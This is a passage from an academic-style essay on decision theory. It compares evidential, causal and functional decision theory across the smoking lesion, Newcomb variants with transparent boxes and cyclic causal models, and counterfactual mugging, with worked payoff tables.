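The defence assumes that the lesion works only through the desire and that the agent knows her desires. Schwarz examines both assumptions in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Bas van Fraassen challenged the first assumption by suggesting a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then trying to smoke and not trying. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends it, and Schwarz agrees.

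Schwarz is more doubtful about the second assumption. Ahmed suggests that nobody could apply a decision theory without knowing her own beliefs and desires. But a theory like EDT only requires that a person's act be the best one given the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she could always meet this requirement without being able to say what she wants.

Ahmed has another argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking would be bad news and that, if she abstains, that will be her reason for abstaining. By abstaining, she then learns at most that she is the sort of person who follows EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So smoking isn't bad news, which contradicts the supposition. The argument is plausible because if we taught EDT to a thousand people picked at random and they all abstained, 200 would still have the lesion, and the group would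 average −16.8. A thousand smokers whom we had taught CDT would average −15.8.

Schwarz responds with a more detailed version of the story. The lesion now causes a desire so strong that people who have it prefer smoking with cancer to having neither. Everyone else has a weak desire at most. The agent doesn't have the lesion, but she knows neither this nor how strong her desire is. People with the lesion smoke even if they follow EDT, so the correlation also holds among followers of EDT. If everyone with the lesion smokes and the other figures stay the same, smoking is worth −56.4 to her and abstaining −1, so EDT tells her to abstain. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because someone who doesn't know her own desires doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news for her. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence rescues EDT only for people who know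 themselves well.

### The same defence in front of the boxes

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem knows her disposition as well as the smoker knows her desire, and acts against it 5% of the time, as in the earlier variant of the shared model. If she knows that she is disposed to one-box, the million is there with probability 0.99 whatever she does, so EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000. If she knows that she is disposed to two-box, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. With this self-knowledge, EDT gives the same values as the twin network does for the closed boxes, so she takes both boxes under EDT, as she would under CDT.

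Eells and Jeffrey were aiming for this result. Anyone who prefers EDT *because* it favours one-boxing will think the defence gives up too much, and has some reason to resist it. A person has a desire to smoke before she starts thinking about whether to smoke, but the disposition that the predictor reads includes how she will reason about the boxes, and she can't inspect that until she has reasoned. In the shared model without slips, knowing her disposition would mean knowing her act. Two-boxing would then have probability zero for a one-boxer, and EDT leaves the value of such an act undefined.

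Beliefs and desires are also a poor guide to what this predictor reads. Nearly everyone who faces the boxes wants money and trusts the predictor, but some take one box and others take both because they follow different decision rules. Khan reports that Eells excluded common causes that work by changing the agent's rule, since the agent would expect whatever made her rational to overwhelm them. This exclusion is reasonable for a lesion but much less so for a predictor who studies how people decide.

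Ahmed's argument from reasons doesn't apply to the choice of boxes either. If an agent one-boxes because EDT recommends it, she learns that she follows EDT, which is what the predictor looked for. A follower of EDT can therefore smoke and one-box without contradiction, provided that she relies on this argument and not on the tickle defence. Schwarz's version of the lesion is still a problem for her.

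### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Jeffrey held that an agent acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation, not on those she starts with. Whether this leads EDT to two-box depends on how her beliefs change as she thinks. Let g be her probability that the million is there if she one-boxes, minus her probability that it is there if she two-boxes. EDT favours one-boxing when g × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so when g is above 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, g starts at 0.98.

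Skyrms proposed the first precise model. The agent has a probability x of ending up two-boxing, which rises when two-boxing looks better and falls when one-boxing does. As x approaches 0 or 1, she becomes surer of what she will do, so g shrinks towards zero. Suppose, for illustration, that g = 3.92 × x × (1 − x), so that g is 0.98 when x is 0.5. If she starts there, one-boxing looks better, and x falls until it reaches about 1 in 3,900, where g is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If x falls any further, two-boxing looks better and x rises again. She therefore remains almost sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up two-boxing only if she was nearly certain of it from the start.

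Eells replied that agents feel some urgency to act, which pushes them out of such indecision. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that this urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences, so adding it to EDT makes a new theory. His own model keeps Skyrms's rule for x but no longer makes g depend on x. The two conditional probabilities move towards each other for as long as the agent deliberates, however sure she is of her choice, and once they are equal they stay equal.

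If each round of reflection halved g, for example, one-boxing would look better for the first nine rounds. After the tenth, g would be 0.00096, two-boxing would look better, and x would start to rise and continue until she was certain of taking both boxes. Huttegger's model doesn't determine what she then believes about the million. She may think it as likely to be there as not, or she may become certain that the box is empty because she has recognised herself as a two-boxer. Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem neither the route nor the relative speed of the two processes affects the final choice, although they matter in some other problems.

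Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop thinking just because two acts look equally good. As long as her act is still evidence about the box, she may have more to learn. Skyrms's point of indecision is also fragile, since the slightest further drop in g makes two-boxing look better and starts her thinking again. This is a good criticism of Skyrms, but it doesn't show that g falls all the way to zero. The model *assumes* that deliberation removes the correlation and works out what follows.

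Schwarz raises a difficulty for the idea that deliberation could supply the missing self-knowledge. An agent who is fairly confident that she will smoke still gets bad news if she learns that she will. Smoking stops being news only when she is certain of it, and by then she has made up her mind. Huttegger avoids part of this difficulty by separating g from the agent's confidence in her choice. But then she has to learn about the common cause from something other than her growing confidence.

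David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted a decision theory to also advise partly rational people, who may be unable to tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of CDT and EDT, and that CDT also makes demands that real people can't meet, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship. This is a fair way to compare ideal versions of the theories, but it gives Lewis's partly rational agent no advice.

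The predictor may also know more about how the agent decides than she can learn by reflection. Huttegger grants that g may then stop short of zero and that she may end up one-boxing. With Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing is still ahead by $9,000 even if g stops at 0.01. He describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", because she believes that something other than her beliefs, her desires and the rule she accepts influences her choice. He therefore limits the agreement between CDT and EDT to agents who act with integrity. This excludes many of the people one would expect to meet in Newcomb's problem, which depends on a predictor who is remarkably good at reading others.

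### A gene fixed at birth

A predictor can also resemble a lesion. Suppose it never studies how the agent thinks and only reads a gene she was born with. Half the population has the gene, and 99% of them one-box, while 99% of the rest two-box. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone with the gene and nobody else. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post on LessWrong, credits Caspar Oesterheld with a problem of this kind, the "Two-Boxing Gene".

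```
G = "yes" with probability 0.5, otherwise "no"                    (gene)
D = "one" with probability 0.99 if G is "yes", otherwise 0.01;
    "two" in all other cases
A = D
P = "one" if G is "yes", otherwise "two"
V = (1,000,000 if P is "one", otherwise 0) + (1,000 if A is "two", otherwise 0)
```

Acts and predictions match 99% of the time, just as they do in the shared model with q at one half. A record of past games, listing only what people chose and what they found, could not tell the two predictors apart. Commitment separates them:

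| Method | Predictor reads the disposition (one box / both) | Predictor reads the gene (one box / both) |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Twin network, she in fact one-boxes | $990,000 / $991,000 | $990,000 / $991,000 |
| Twin network, she in fact two-boxes | $10,000 / $11,000 | $10,000 / $11,000 |
| Commitment before the predictor looks | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |

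The twin network rows are for an intervention on the act. A commitment replaces the line for D, but P no longer depends on that line now that the predictor reads genes. A device that makes its buyer one-box was worth $979,000 to a follower of CDT before the scan. Against the gene reader it costs her $1,000 whenever she gets it, even if she gets it as a baby and the predictor reads her genes fifty years later. Only a change to the gene could affect the prediction. The twin network and precommitment therefore agree, as they did about smoking, and both favour two-boxing.

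When the predictor reads a gene, CDT two-boxes, as it does whenever the agent can no longer change the predictor's information. Updateless CDT also two-boxes here, although it one-boxes when the predictor reads the agent's decision rule. Simple EDT one-boxes, because one-boxing is still strong evidence that the million is there. An EDT agent who could tell by introspection whether she had the gene would take both boxes.

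The argument from wealth also supports two-boxing here. If we randomly assigned people to learn EDT or CDT and they acted on what they had learned, half the followers of each theory would have the gene. The EDT followers would one-box and average $500,000, while the CDT followers would two-box and average $501,000. One-boxers in the general population are far richer than two-boxers only because the gene causes both one-boxing and wealth.

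*Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that under FDT, an agent who controls her own algorithm also controls what her twin's copy does. A gene may have helped produce her algorithm, but it isn't a copy or model of it, and it would be the same gene if the algorithm returned a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about the lesion, which causes cancer regardless of anyone's future decisions. An FDT agent therefore smokes, and she two-boxes against the gene reader for $501,000 rather than $500,000.

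| Case | CDT | EDT, without self-knowledge | EDT, with the tickle defence | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Predictor reads the disposition | Two-box | One-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Predictor reads the gene | Two-box | One-box | Two-box | Two-box, with an exception |

The exception concerns how the predictor learned which gene to look for. *Did EDT get it right all along?* reports an argument by Wei Dai about updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. Suppose the predictor compares many people's genes with their choices, and some of those people reason exactly as the agent does. If their shared reasoning leads to one-boxing, the predictor will list their genes as one-boxing genes. The list then indirectly records what the agent's own decision function returns, which gives her a reason to one-box. She has no such reason if the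 predictor chose the gene without this kind of study. An FDT agent therefore needs to know how the predictor chose the gene, and not only that the gene is correlated with one-boxing, which is all an EDT agent needs to know.

*Did EDT get it right all along?* tries to remove the ambiguity with a case in which a being called Omega creates the agent and tosses a coin. On heads, Omega makes her a one-boxer and puts the million in the opaque box. On tails, it makes her a two-boxer and leaves the box empty. The post defends one-boxing, since everyone who does it finds the million. The post also calls it strange that an FDT-like agent would change her answer if Omega instead simulated her after creating her and filled the box according to the result. The match between choices and payoffs is the same in both versions.

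A commenter on the post replies with a story about three teachers, one each of CDT, EDT and an FDT-like theory. Each raises one child from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. Whatever they were taught, the heads child takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and the tails child takes both and gets $1,000. Every teacher's pupils average $500,500, so learning EDT isn't what makes the heads children rich. The tails child who learned EDT intends to take one box but mysteriously takes both. The post's author answers that Omega would have taken the teaching into account, perhaps by making tails children whom nobody could persuade of EDT. But if Omega determines which theory each child ends up believing, no argument for a theory can make anyone richer, and the example can't show which theory is better to follow.

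Another case in the same discussion involves a predictor that gathered its information ten years ago, before the agent had studied any decision theory. The commenter thinks the right choice depends on what the predictor found out. If it foresaw everything she would learn and what she would conclude, she should one-box. If it found out only whether her younger self would have one-boxed in the ordinary problem, her present reasoning played no part in the prediction, and she should two-box. Under CDT, she should two-box in both cases.

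## Transparent boxes and circular models

In every case so far, the agent has chosen without seeing what the opaque box holds. In the next variant, which MacDermott and colleagues credit to Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other before taking one box or both.

Her act can now depend on what she sees, so we have to describe her by a policy. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies. She can always take one box or always take both. She can also be a *matching* agent, who takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, or a *contrary* agent, who takes both boxes if the million is there and only the empty one if it isn't.

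Suppose first that the predictor never errs and that it predicts her actual act. With f for her policy and B for the state of the box, the model is:

```
B = "full" if A is "one", otherwise "empty"
A = f(B)
V = (1,000,000 if B is "full", otherwise 0) + (1,000 if A is "two", otherwise 0)
```

The first line needs the value of A and the second needs the value of B. If f responds to the contents, the arrows run from the box to the act and back again, which is a cycle. With closed boxes, the arrow from act to prediction was only shorthand for a common cause, but here there is also a real arrow in the other direction. No computer could run these lines in order. We can still ask which values of B and A satisfy both lines at once:

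| Policy | Values that satisfy both lines | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | full, one | $1,000,000 |
| Always two | empty, two | $1,000 |
| Matching: one if full, two if empty | full, one; or empty, two | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Contrary: two if full, one if empty | none | none |

If an agent makes the same choice whatever the box contains, her model has no cycle and one solution. The matching agent's model has two solutions, one in which the box is full and she takes one box, and another in which it is empty and she takes both. The predictor is right in both. The problem does not determine which solution occurs, and her payoff differs by $999,000 between them.

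If the contrary agent sees a full box, she takes both, so the box should have been empty. If she sees an empty box, she takes only one, so it should have been full. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, such an agent falsifies any prediction. Alan Turing used the same trick, giving the forecast to a program that does the opposite, to prove that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. A person could behave like the contrary agent out of spite, but no predictor could always be right about her act and always let her see the prediction first.

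Allowing the predictor a 1% chance of error doesn't guarantee that the equations have a solution. When the predictor errs, the box has to be full if the agent takes both and empty if she takes one. The equations then have two solutions for the contrary agent and none for the matching agent. When the predictor is right, they still have none for the contrary agent.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) develops a kind of game theory in which players assume that others foresee their moves. The outcome has to be a fixed point, meaning that it still comes about when everyone has foreseen it. The paper proves that each of its games has exactly one such outcome. But the proof assumes that all players reason as the theory prescribes and know this about each other, so it doesn't cover an agent who has adopted the contrary policy.

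### What a cyclic model needs

Cycles are common outside decision theory. Genes regulate each other, and people's spending both depends on their incomes and affects them. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) studies causal models whose equations may be circular. It defines a solution as a set of random variables that satisfies all the equations with probability 1, while the background variables keep their given distribution. Without cycles, a model always has a solution and its distribution is unique, but a model with cycles may have no solution, or several with different distributions.

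Interventions can change which of these is the case. One of their examples has three equations:

```
X1 = X2 + E1
X2 = X1 + X3 + E2
X3 = -X1 + E3
```

The background variables E1, E2 and E3 are independent and normally distributed. Substituting the third equation into the second gives X2 = E2 + E3, and the other equations then determine X1 and X3. If we intervene to set X3 to 1, the first two equations can both hold only if E1 + E2 = −1. This has probability zero, so the model no longer has a solution. If we also set X2 to 1, the model has a solution again, with X1 = 1 + E1.

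The contrary agent's model also has no solution until we set her act. Setting it removes her policy from the model, and the act then determines what is in the box. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. These figures shouldn't persuade anyone, because the model treats the contents of the box as an effect of the act.

We therefore need unique solvability. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) explains this loosely as the requirement that the equations for a group of variables have one solution in terms of the other variables that appear in them. A model that meets this requirement for every group is called *simple*. The matching agent's model is not simple. The first line determines the box given the act, and the second determines the act given the box, but the two lines together have two solutions.

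Bongers and colleagues define a twin model for cyclic equations much as Balke and Pearl did for ordinary ones, so the twin of a cyclic model contains the cycle twice, and both halves share the same background variables. When the matching agent has seen the million, we enter that observation in the factual half. Before any intervention, the starred half should repeat the factual one. But its equations also allow an empty box and an agent who takes both boxes, because no background variable records which of the two solutions occurred. Abduction therefore can't carry that information into the starred half, and the twin model doesn't determine what would have happened even if everything had been the same. For the contrary agent, the factual half has no solution, so she has nothing to observe.

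Simple models avoid this. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift–Scale Interventions*, by Saha, Rathore and Garain, uses a theorem from the 2021 version of the theory by Bongers, Forré, Peters and Mooij: intervening on a simple model, or making a twin of it, always produces another simple model. Counterfactuals in a simple model therefore have definite probabilities, even if the model contains cycles.

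Saha and colleagues also give a condition under which a model is sure to be simple: when any two settings of the inside variables are fed into the equations, the results are always closer together than the settings were, by at least some fixed factor. In their example, consumption is 0.5 times income plus 1, and income is 0.4 times consumption plus 0.5, each with some noise. An extra unit of income raises consumption by 0.5, which raises income by 0.2, which raises consumption by 0.1, and so on. The feedback fades, and on average consumption settles at 1.5625 and income at 1.125. With the boxes, the feedback doesn't fade, because a different act changes the contents completely and, for a matching or contrary agent, different contents change the act completely.

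Saha and colleagues describe a common way of reading cyclic equations, as the resting state of a process that has had time to settle. Income and consumption have that time, but the predictor fills the box once and the agent chooses once, so there is no process for the circular equations to summarise. They only describe what would have to be true if the predictor were always right.

### Letting the predictor run a copy

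The way out is to say how the predictor arrives at its forecast. Suppose it runs a copy of the agent and lets the copy see a full box:

```
C = f("full")                                  (what the copy does)
B = "full" if C is "one", otherwise "empty"
A = f(B)
```

The copy's input is now a constant, so there is no arrow from the real box to the copy, and the lines execute in order. If the predictor were perfect, an agent who always two-boxes would never see a full box, but a program can still receive a picture of one.

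Most writers choose this version. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for example, the million is there only if the predictor believes that the agent would take just that box "upon seeing both boxes full". But the predictor could equally let the copy see an empty box, or run two copies and give one of each to them. The choice changes the payoffs:

| The predictor fills the box if | Always one | Always two | Matching | Contrary |
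|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that sees a full box takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A copy that sees an empty box takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both of these copies take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| At least one of them takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The contrary policy goes from worst to best when the copy sees an empty box instead of a full one. The copy takes only the empty box and leaves the $1,000, so the predictor puts in the million and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor is still accurate, because it forecast only what she would do if she saw an empty box. To define the problem, one must therefore specify what the simulated agent sees as well as that the predictor simulates her.

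Once that is fixed, precommitment needs no separate calculation, because the program and payoffs stay the same. An agent who commits before the copy runs chooses f, and her choice replaces f in both lines that use it. If the copy sees a full box, she should commit to one-boxing whenever she finds the million. If it sees an empty box, she should commit to the opposite policy.

The copied model can also cope with errors. If the predictor misreports what the copy did 1% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

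| Policy | The copy sees a full box | The copy sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Matching | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Contrary | $10,010 | $990,990 |

When the predictor's copy sees a full box, the matching policy earns $10 more on average than the next best policy. Its followers do what the predictor rewards, and in the 1% of cases where they find the box empty anyway, they can still take the $1,000. For this reason, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* finds that FDT does better with transparent boxes than with closed ones. The matching policy also beats "always two" once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.025%, slightly below the 50.05% that one-boxing required with closed boxes.

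From here on, the copy sees a full box and the predictor is 99% accurate.

### After the agent has looked

Suppose the agent finds the million. In the twin network, she enters B = "full" in the factual half. Either the copy took one box and the predictor reported it correctly, or the copy took both and the predictor erred. Her policy and any error by the predictor come from the shared background, so the starred box is full in either case. Intervening on A\* then gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both.

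CDT computes E[V | do(A = a), B = full], EDT computes E[V | A = a, B = full], and both get the same values. With closed boxes, EDT favoured one-boxing because the act was evidence about the contents. Once the agent has seen the contents, the act gives her no further evidence about them, and her choice only determines whether she also gets the $1,000.

| Method | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
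| Twin network on the act, CDT or EDT, box seen full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Twin network on the act, CDT or EDT, box seen empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Commitment before the prediction about what to do if the box is full | $990,010 | $11,000 |

(The last row assumes that she takes both boxes if she finds the million missing.)

EDT gives this answer only because the predictor sometimes errs. If the predictor never erred, taking both boxes after seeing the million would have probability zero, so its value under EDT would be undefined.

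Making the box transparent lowers an EDT agent's expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000, because the predictor foresees that she will take both boxes if she sees the million. Before the prediction, she would pay up to $979,000 to have the glass painted over. The LessWrong entry *Newcomb's Problem* uses the transparent version to show that EDT doesn't always match the behaviour of the people who end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of FDT that its followers never assign a negative value to information. In this problem, an FDT agent adopts the matching policy, and seeing into the box is worth $10 to her.

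MacDermott and colleagues formalise the difference by having their FDT agent maximise E[V | do(f)], the expected payoff under an intervention on the policy, without conditioning on what she has observed. This property is called *updatelessness*. Updateless CDT shares it and also one-boxes here.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the case as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can read people with 99% accuracy will take the agent to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival, but he has no way to make her pay. Once in the city, she is in a position like that of someone facing the full box, because she has already been rescued and gains nothing by paying. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore don't pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert. The FDT answer looks less strange in this story, perhaps because most people think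 you should pay your rescuer anyway.

Intervening on the disposition instead of the act made a twin network agree with precommitment when the boxes were closed, but it doesn't when they are transparent. Suppose an agent with the matching policy sees the million. She infers that the predictor reported the copy correctly. Replacing her policy with "always two" in the starred half empties the box and leaves her $1,000, so she does better with her own policy. An agent who always takes both boxes and sees the million infers that the predictor erred, and that error stays in the shared background. If we replace her policy with the matching one, the copy takes one box, the predictor misreports it, and she finds an empty box and takes the $1,000. With her own policy she gets $1,001,000. The twin network therefore favors whichever policy the agent already has, whereas someone who commits before the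 prediction has seen nothing and should choose the matching policy whichever agent she is. This difference comes from the observation, which has a similar effect in problems without boxes.

### Schwarz's objection

An agent who follows FDT and sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind, even though nothing she does can empty the box. She considers what the box would contain if FDT recommended two-boxing, and since the answer is "probably nothing", she takes one box. Schwarz calls FDT's advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. According to him, what the box would have held under a different recommendation is irrelevant to someone who can see what it holds.

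He adds that FDT sometimes evaluates an act using only scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. In the transparent-box case with a perfect predictor, for example, FDT assigns a value of $1,000 to the policy of taking both boxes when both are full. But in the scenario that yields this figure, one box is empty, so the agent never performs that act.

The sum an FDT agent leaves behind can be much larger than $1,000. If the first box holds $900,000 and everything else stays the same, the matching policy is worth $999,000 before the prediction, and "always two" is worth $910,000. So an FDT agent who sees both sums will leave the $900,000. Schwarz makes the same point with a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1. If the blackmailer is good enough at predicting who pays, FDT recommends refusing, even when you have already received the threat.

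One of his examples applies only if the predictor's copy saw an empty box. He describes an agent who finds the box *empty* and objects to the idea that she would get a million by taking only that box. FDT does recommend taking only the empty box and leaving the $1,000 if the copy also saw it empty, but if the copy saw a full box, FDT recommends taking both boxes when the million is missing.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection by pointing to results. Of a thousand CDT followers, about 990 would find an empty box and leave with $1,000, and about 10 would find a full one and leave with $1,001,000. Of a thousand FDT followers, about 990 would find a full box and leave with $1,000,000, and about 10 would find an empty one and leave with $1,000. On average, the FDT followers would get $990,010 and the CDT followers $11,000. But among people who saw the same thing, CDT followers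 do at least as well as FDT followers, and those who saw the million get $1,000 more.

Schwarz accepts the averages. He agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a rich agent should consider which situations the agent's dispositions would get it into. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and on that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test. A reader named James proposes treating each thought experiment as a software test: the theory outputs a strategy, the experiment returns a score, and the theory passes if no other strategy scores higher. Schwarz replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. I think he is right, because scoring whole strategies from before the prediction assumes that the earlier standpoint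 is the one that matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Another commenter, artifax, argues that if the predictor is perfect, a follower of CDT can't see a million, so it makes no sense to praise her for what she would do if she saw it. Schwarz answers that he always had fallible predictors in mind. With a fallible predictor, a follower of CDT will rarely see a million, but if she does, she still has to act.

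Readers of the post also tried to separate the structure of the problem from the appeal of a million dollars. In a version that Schwarz worked out from one reader's example, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks him to give $9 back, though she can't make him do so. She convinces him that she paid $20 only because she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and that she would otherwise have paid $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares the $11 he would have left with the $10 he would have received, and returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps the $20. Fred's $20 corresponds to the full box, but few people will feel that keeping it is greedy. A defender of FDT can still say that Freds who return the money end up with $11 while the others get $10, which is true but repeats the argument from averages.

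Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse by any standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. His existence plays the same role as the visible million in the transparent-box problem. James objects that the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way, so the two choices weren't the same. Schwarz replies that he only assumed the man has *reason to believe* they were, and asks for a proper calculation. That calculation requires a rule for what else changes when FDT's output changes, which FDT doesn't yet have.

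### Who is looking at the box?

The most interesting reply is that the agent may know less than Schwarz thinks. In a comment that one of Schwarz's readers passed on, the LessWrong user dxu argues that the person in the story may not be the real agent. She could be a hypothetical version of herself whose behaviour the predictor is working out, and her own decision determines which she is. If she would take both boxes on seeing the million, the real box would almost certainly be empty, so if she sees a full box, she is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

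Chris Leong reached a similar question from the other direction. His post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (also titled *Open-Box Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*) assumes a perfect predictor that forecasts what you would do if you saw the million. If you see it, you must be going to one-box, because otherwise it wouldn't be there. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he describes such a problem as trivial, since only one option is consistent with what you know. He had earlier restored the choice by having you "erase", or forget, the fact that you had seen the million, but he came to doubt this approach. In a comment on the first post, he agrees that "you see a full box" should mean that you or a simulation of you sees it. But he insists that this reinterpretation needs a justification, because the usual statement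 of the problem mentions only you.

If the reinterpretation is right, an agent doesn't need FDT to take one box. Dawn Drescher, in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, considers how different simulation schemes affect CDT and EDT, and finds that uncertainty about whether one is the copy does the trick. The arithmetic for CDT is short. Let s be the agent's probability, on seeing a full box, that she is the copy, and suppose that she cares about the money the real agent will receive. If she is the copy, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. The real agent then gets at least $1,000,000, where she would otherwise have found an empty box and taken $1,000. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. She should therefore take one box if

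s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds when s is above 0.1%. If she finds the box empty, she knows that she isn't the copy, because the copy sees a full one, and she takes both. CDT has led her to the matching policy.

The same reasoning works if the copy sees an empty box. An agent who sees the million then knows that she is real and takes both boxes. One who sees an empty box may be the copy, so she takes only that box to cause the real box to be full. This is the contrary policy, which is the best one against that predictor. In both versions, an ordinary CDT agent who can't tell whether she is the copy does what she would have committed to doing.

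For the same reason, the reply is a weak defence of FDT against Schwarz. If the agent has to take seriously that she may be the copy, CDT also recommends the matching policy, so FDT needs no defence in that case. If she doesn't, FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000. For instance, the predictor might use a questionnaire and never run a copy of her that could see a box. She can then be certain that she is real and that the million is in front of her, and her only remaining reason to take one box is that people who do so usually find it full.

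## Counterfactual mugging, where the coin has already landed

Suppose the boxes are closed again, and an agent in the shared model takes both and finds only $1,000. She asks what she would have got with the other disposition. In the twin network, we enter her act and her payoff in the factual half. Her act fixes U at "two". Her payoff shows that the predictor expected her to two-box, as she did, so N is fixed at "correct". The starred half shares N, so if we set D\* to "one", the predictor predicts her choice correctly there too and she gets exactly $1,000,000. If we set D\* to "two", she gets the same $1,000.

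Before the prediction, the one-boxing disposition was worth $990,000 and the two-boxing disposition $11,000. Both methods favour the one-boxing disposition, but their numbers differ because someone who commits in advance has to allow for a 1% chance that the predictor errs, while this agent has learned that it didn't.

If she had found $1,001,000, she would have learned that the predictor did err. With the same error, a one-boxing disposition would have earned her nothing:

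| What a two-boxer finds | Probability | Value of a one-boxing disposition | Value of a two-boxing disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,001,000 | 0.01 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Weighted average | | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The bottom row contains the precommitment values because the twin network's values, averaged over everything an agent might observe, always equal the values from before the observation. If one observation raises the value of a disposition, another must lower it. The observation that reverses the advice is rare in this problem, but it occurs half the time in the next one.

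### The coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a predictor who tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails. The predictor is honest and can work out what you would have done. You had never heard of the deal, so you could not have committed beforehand.

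```
H = "heads" with probability 0.5, otherwise "tails"
U = "pay" with probability q, otherwise "refuse"

D = U                                   (her policy if she is asked)
V = 10,000 if H is "heads" and D is "pay";
    -100 if H is "tails" and D is "pay";
    0 in all other cases
```

With the closed boxes, the two methods disagreed only when one replaced the act and the other replaced the disposition. Here both replace the policy D, so that difference can't explain a disagreement. In the twin network, the agent enters H = "tails" in the factual half. The starred half shares the coin, so the coin has landed tails there too.

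| Method | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Twin network, after tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Twin network, after heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| Precommitment before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |

After tails, the twin network favours refusing, but precommitment favours paying. Committing to pay is better if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay when the predictor asks, though both would have agreed to if asked beforehand. As with the transparent boxes, a follower of EDT already knows the fact that her act might otherwise have been evidence about. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that even CDT seems to favour paying if the predictor keeps coming back, because paying today makes a $10,000 reward more likely next time. Nesov rules this out by making the deal unique.

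He also makes the coin deterministic, so that heads was never going to come up. This weakens a reply that worked for the transparent boxes, namely that the agent may be the predictor's copy. Suppose the predictor investigates her only after heads, by telling a copy of her that the coin landed tails. Then a follower of CDT who cares about the real agent's money should pay once her probability of being the copy exceeds about 1%. But if heads never happens, this predictor never runs a copy. Even a predictor that does investigate may not need a copy, since, as a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* points out, checking which decision theory she follows may be enough.

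### When an observation makes no difference

We can derive here, from the standard definitions of an intervention and a counterfactual, when the two methods give equal values. Let u stand for a complete setting of the background variables, and let V_d(u) be the payoff when we replace the equation for D by the constant d and run the other equations on u. Precommitment averages this payoff over the original probabilities:

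E[V | do(D = d)] = sum over u of P(u) × V_d(u)

The twin network averages the same payoff over the probabilities that abduction leaves after the observation e:

E[V_d | e] = sum over u of P(u | e) × V_d(u)

Only the weights differ. If e is independent of V_d, then learning e leaves the probability of every possible value of V_d unchanged, and the two expectations are equal. For the expectations alone, somewhat less is enough. Let I be 1 when e occurs and 0 otherwise. The definition of conditional expectation then gives

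E[V_d | e] − E[V | do(D = d)] = Cov(I, V_d) / P(e)

so the values match exactly when the observation is uncorrelated with the payoff that d would bring.

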